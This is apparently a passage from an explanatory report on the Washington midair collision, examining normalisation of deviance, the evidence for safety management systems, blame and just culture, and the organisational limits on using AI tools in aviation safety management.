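Removing a risk often means running fewer flights, which costs money and annoys influential people. The radar facility that guided aircraft towards Washington had agreed to leave four miles between arrivals so a departure could fit into each gap. An FAA review found that the gap was shorter about 40 per cent of the time. Airlines made this worse by bunching their flights around the start of each hour.

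In 2023 the facility asked for a lower arrival rate. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". Software for spacing out arrivals had been in place for at least ten years, but nobody had switched it on, and in February 2025 the project was on hold for lack of money.

Controllers therefore created gaps by moving some jets to runway 33, which they called "making it work". That was why the jet was crossing Route 4 on the night of the accident. Controllers took on the extra risk because the people who could have reduced the traffic didn't. An SMS is supposed to prevent this by specifying who may accept a risk, but nobody had to approve a workaround that controllers used every day.

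In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they gave one controller both the helicopter and airliner positions. The NTSB thinks the change made supervisors less likely to consider the risk of combining the positions. It also left later analysts, human or AI, without a record of those decisions.

The Army had far too few people for the work. The brigade's one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and could spend only about half their time on flight safety. The battalion's safety officer was also a pilot, and about three quarters of their safety work was on ground safety and occupational health. An airline usually has several people working full-time on flight safety. Defence policy required the Army to monitor flight data, but the department had not funded it. Buying the office an AI system would have been pointless without data to analyse and someone to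 read the results.

Organisations short of time and money tend to choose cheap remedies. In 2017 Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 investigations of serious incidents at an American teaching hospital. Training was the most common remedy, at about a fifth of the total, and the same types of incident kept recurring. Training is easy to arrange and record as complete, whereas redesigning equipment or reducing workload needs a budget and a senior manager's approval.

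### How deviation becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on previous flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and saw the next shuttle return safely. They gradually came to accept more damage as normal. Vaughan argued that this could happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule or ignoring safety.

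The NTSB found a similar pattern at Washington. Helicopter crews knew that asking for visual separation kept traffic moving, and controllers approved it as early as possible. An Army instructor told investigators that crews sometimes reported traffic in sight before they had seen it, if it was far away and posed no immediate threat. Controllers took these reports to mean that the crew could see the other aircraft, and each uneventful flight made the routine seem safer than it was.

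AI can learn to treat this sort of routine as normal. An anomaly detector would probably have missed the high flights, because half of all flights on that part of the route were that high. A fixed altitude check would have found the problem almost at once. Someone would then have had to find out why so many crews were too high. Part of the reason was that the helicopters' altimeters could give wrong readings while staying within their permitted error, which telling crews to follow the limit more carefully would not have fixed. The Army had not made this possible error clear to its pilots.

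### Whether safety management systems reduce accidents

Before the collision, the FAA's air traffic organisation had a well-documented safety management system, with a policy that described all four components, but the agency had given controllers no formal training in it. The FAA requires an airline that finds a hazard to tell others who could reduce it, but Price notes that the agency's guidance for its own air traffic organisation did not call for sharing hazard information with outsiders.

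One accident can't show that safety management systems don't work, since nobody knows how many others they prevented. Research on their effectiveness is generally favourable but limited. Matthew Thomas (2012) reviewed it for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau and found only 37 relevant studies, few of them about transport. Thomas concluded that the systems appeared to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but couldn't tell which parts were responsible. Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed similar systems for workplace health and safety in 2007. Most results were positive, but they judged the studies too few and too weak to support a recommendation for or against the systems.

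Stronger evidence came from Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel (2024), who compared American workplaces certified to an international safety standard with similar uncertified ones. Certification was followed by about 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. The injuries were mostly everyday ones, such as falls and cuts, and a system that prevents these may do little to prevent a midair collision.

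Aviation is hard to study in this way because all American airlines had to have a safety management system by 2018, leaving no similar airlines without one for comparison, and because major accidents are too rare to reveal a modest improvement. The evidence supports having such a system, but certification does little to show whether managers act on the system's findings.

### What AI adds to these limits

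The Flight Safety Foundation asked aviation professionals at its 2026 forum what makes AI difficult to use in safety management. They said that AI doesn't make up for a weak reporting culture, unclear accountability or an inability to carry out safety actions. These are practitioners' views, and the foundation did not measure how common each problem is, but the Washington case supports all three points.

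One of their concerns was that AI could produce findings faster than managers can deal with them. Suppose a safety office receives 20 findings a month and can resolve 25. If a new AI tool raises the number received to 60, the backlog grows by 35 a month and reaches 420 after a year. A new finding at the end of that queue would wait almost 17 months. Putting the most serious findings first helps, but the office also has to close minor ones without a full investigation or hire more people. Managers may instead shorten every analysis, because the AI has made the work look quick.

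The forum's participants also worried about surveillance. Software that monitors radio calls and flight recordings could reveal hazards like those at Washington. But if managers use it to discipline individuals, staff may stop volunteering the explanations that recordings can't provide. Participants suggested setting limits on the use of such data before introducing a tool, explaining those limits to staff, and preventing managers from using the results for inappropriate discipline.

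Many organisations will buy their AI from an outside company, as the FAA did with SMART. A safety office may then be unable to inspect the model, or to recover its own data in a usable form if it changes supplier. Participants recommended settling data rights and exit arrangements in the contract. The organisation should also insist on notice before the supplier changes the model, or it won't be able to tell whether a sudden drop in alerts is due to safer flying or to a change in the model.

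Unclear ownership may be the hardest of these problems to notice. If an AI system flags a dangerous route, the data team may consider its work finished once the alert appears on a dashboard. The safety office may assume that the air traffic managers have seen it, while the managers may be waiting for the safety office's recommendation. This could happen at Washington even when warnings came from named colleagues. An automated alert is easier to ignore because nobody will telephone to ask what happened to it.

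### Blame and just culture

In a just culture, as European aviation law defines it, front-line staff aren't punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain unacceptable. The aim is both to treat staff fairly and to learn about mistakes, which people rarely report if they could lose their jobs.

In 2001, Denmark changed its law to protect air traffic controllers who reported incidents. The country's air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The number rose because controllers had started to report incidents that were already happening, not because the airspace had become more dangerous.

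Like clinicians, other operators may be blamed whether they follow an AI's advice or override it. With hindsight, investigators can say that someone who followed wrong advice should have noticed the error, and that someone who overrode correct advice had a clear warning.

Unequal blame can push operators towards one of these mistakes. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, F the personal cost of being blamed for following wrong advice, and O the cost of being blamed for overriding right advice. Overriding is the safer choice for the operator's career when pF > (1 − p)O, or

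p > O/(O + F).

If wrongly overriding the system is three times as bad for the operator as wrongly following it, the operator is better off following its advice unless that advice is at least 75 per cent likely to be wrong. But if both mistakes would do equal harm to passengers, the operator should override the advice when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. Between 50 and 75 per cent, the operator therefore has a personal reason to follow the advice even though overriding it would be safer for passengers.

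Some evidence suggests that people judge a missed diagnosis more harshly when an AI had caught the problem. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI system had detected the bleed, 73 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. Real jurors hear more evidence and argue with each other, but a radiologist who knew of this result would have good reason to hesitate before rejecting an AI's finding.

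A fairer review would compare the operator's decision with what other qualified people would have done with the same display, workload and time. The organisation can test this in a simulator. If six out of ten colleagues accept the same wrong advice, disciplining the one who was on duty won't prevent the next accident. Investigators also need a record of what the system displayed and which version was running, because the operator's memory may be wrong and the supplier may have updated the model since.

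Just culture has to cover managers as well. After the collision, the FAA reassigned managers at the Washington tower, which the NTSB considered inconsistent with a good safety culture. Senior people should be protected from blame for honest mistakes, but they still have to explain and answer for decisions within their control, such as leaving a proposal unanswered for years.

### Making sure somebody acts

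The forum's participants recommended naming an owner for each part of an AI-supported process, including data quality, human review and corrective action. The owner of a corrective action needs enough authority to carry it out or a direct route to someone who has it. If the controllers' proposal to move Route 4 had gone to a named manager with 60 days to respond, the manager could have accepted it, rejected it with reasons or referred it to someone more senior. If the manager missed the deadline, the proposal could have gone automatically to the next level. A deadline doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it would have shown whether anyone had responded.

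Some of the 50 recommendations in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* address the same gaps. The NTSB calls for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of where they happen. It also asks the FAA to tell everyone involved in an encounter while the data are still available. With the database, airlines, helicopter operators and local controllers would see the same numbers, and outsiders could ask why nothing had changed. Any definition will leave out some dangerous events, so the FAA would still need people's reports.

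People who report safety problems have to get a reply as well as legal protection. Research cited by the NTSB found that pilots fail to report because of the effort, fear of the consequences, and doubt that anything will improve. Legal protection addresses only the fear. AI could reduce the effort by filling in routine details from the flight data for the pilot to check, but a manager has to address the doubt by telling people what happened to their reports.

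An organisation can test an AI system on new data by running it in parallel with the existing process, but it can also test the system on old data. The FAA could give a model everything recorded for every large airport before the collision and see how high it ranked Route 4. The model's training data would have to exclude any later information, since a modern language model was probably trained on text about the accident. The test should also count how many other places the model ranked as highly, because a model that put Washington in the top ten would be far more useful than one that put it in the top 200.

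Finally, someone has to check whether the action worked. Counts of close encounters can show this within months. On the two river routes, helicopters and aeroplanes came within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month, or about 17 times in three months. If a new route had no effect, the chance of eight or fewer encounters in the next three months would be about 1 or 2 per cent, assuming that encounters are independent and traffic stays the same. If helicopters flew less often that season, the count would fall anyway, so analysts should divide it by the number of flights. They should also check whether encounters have increased on neighbouring routes.
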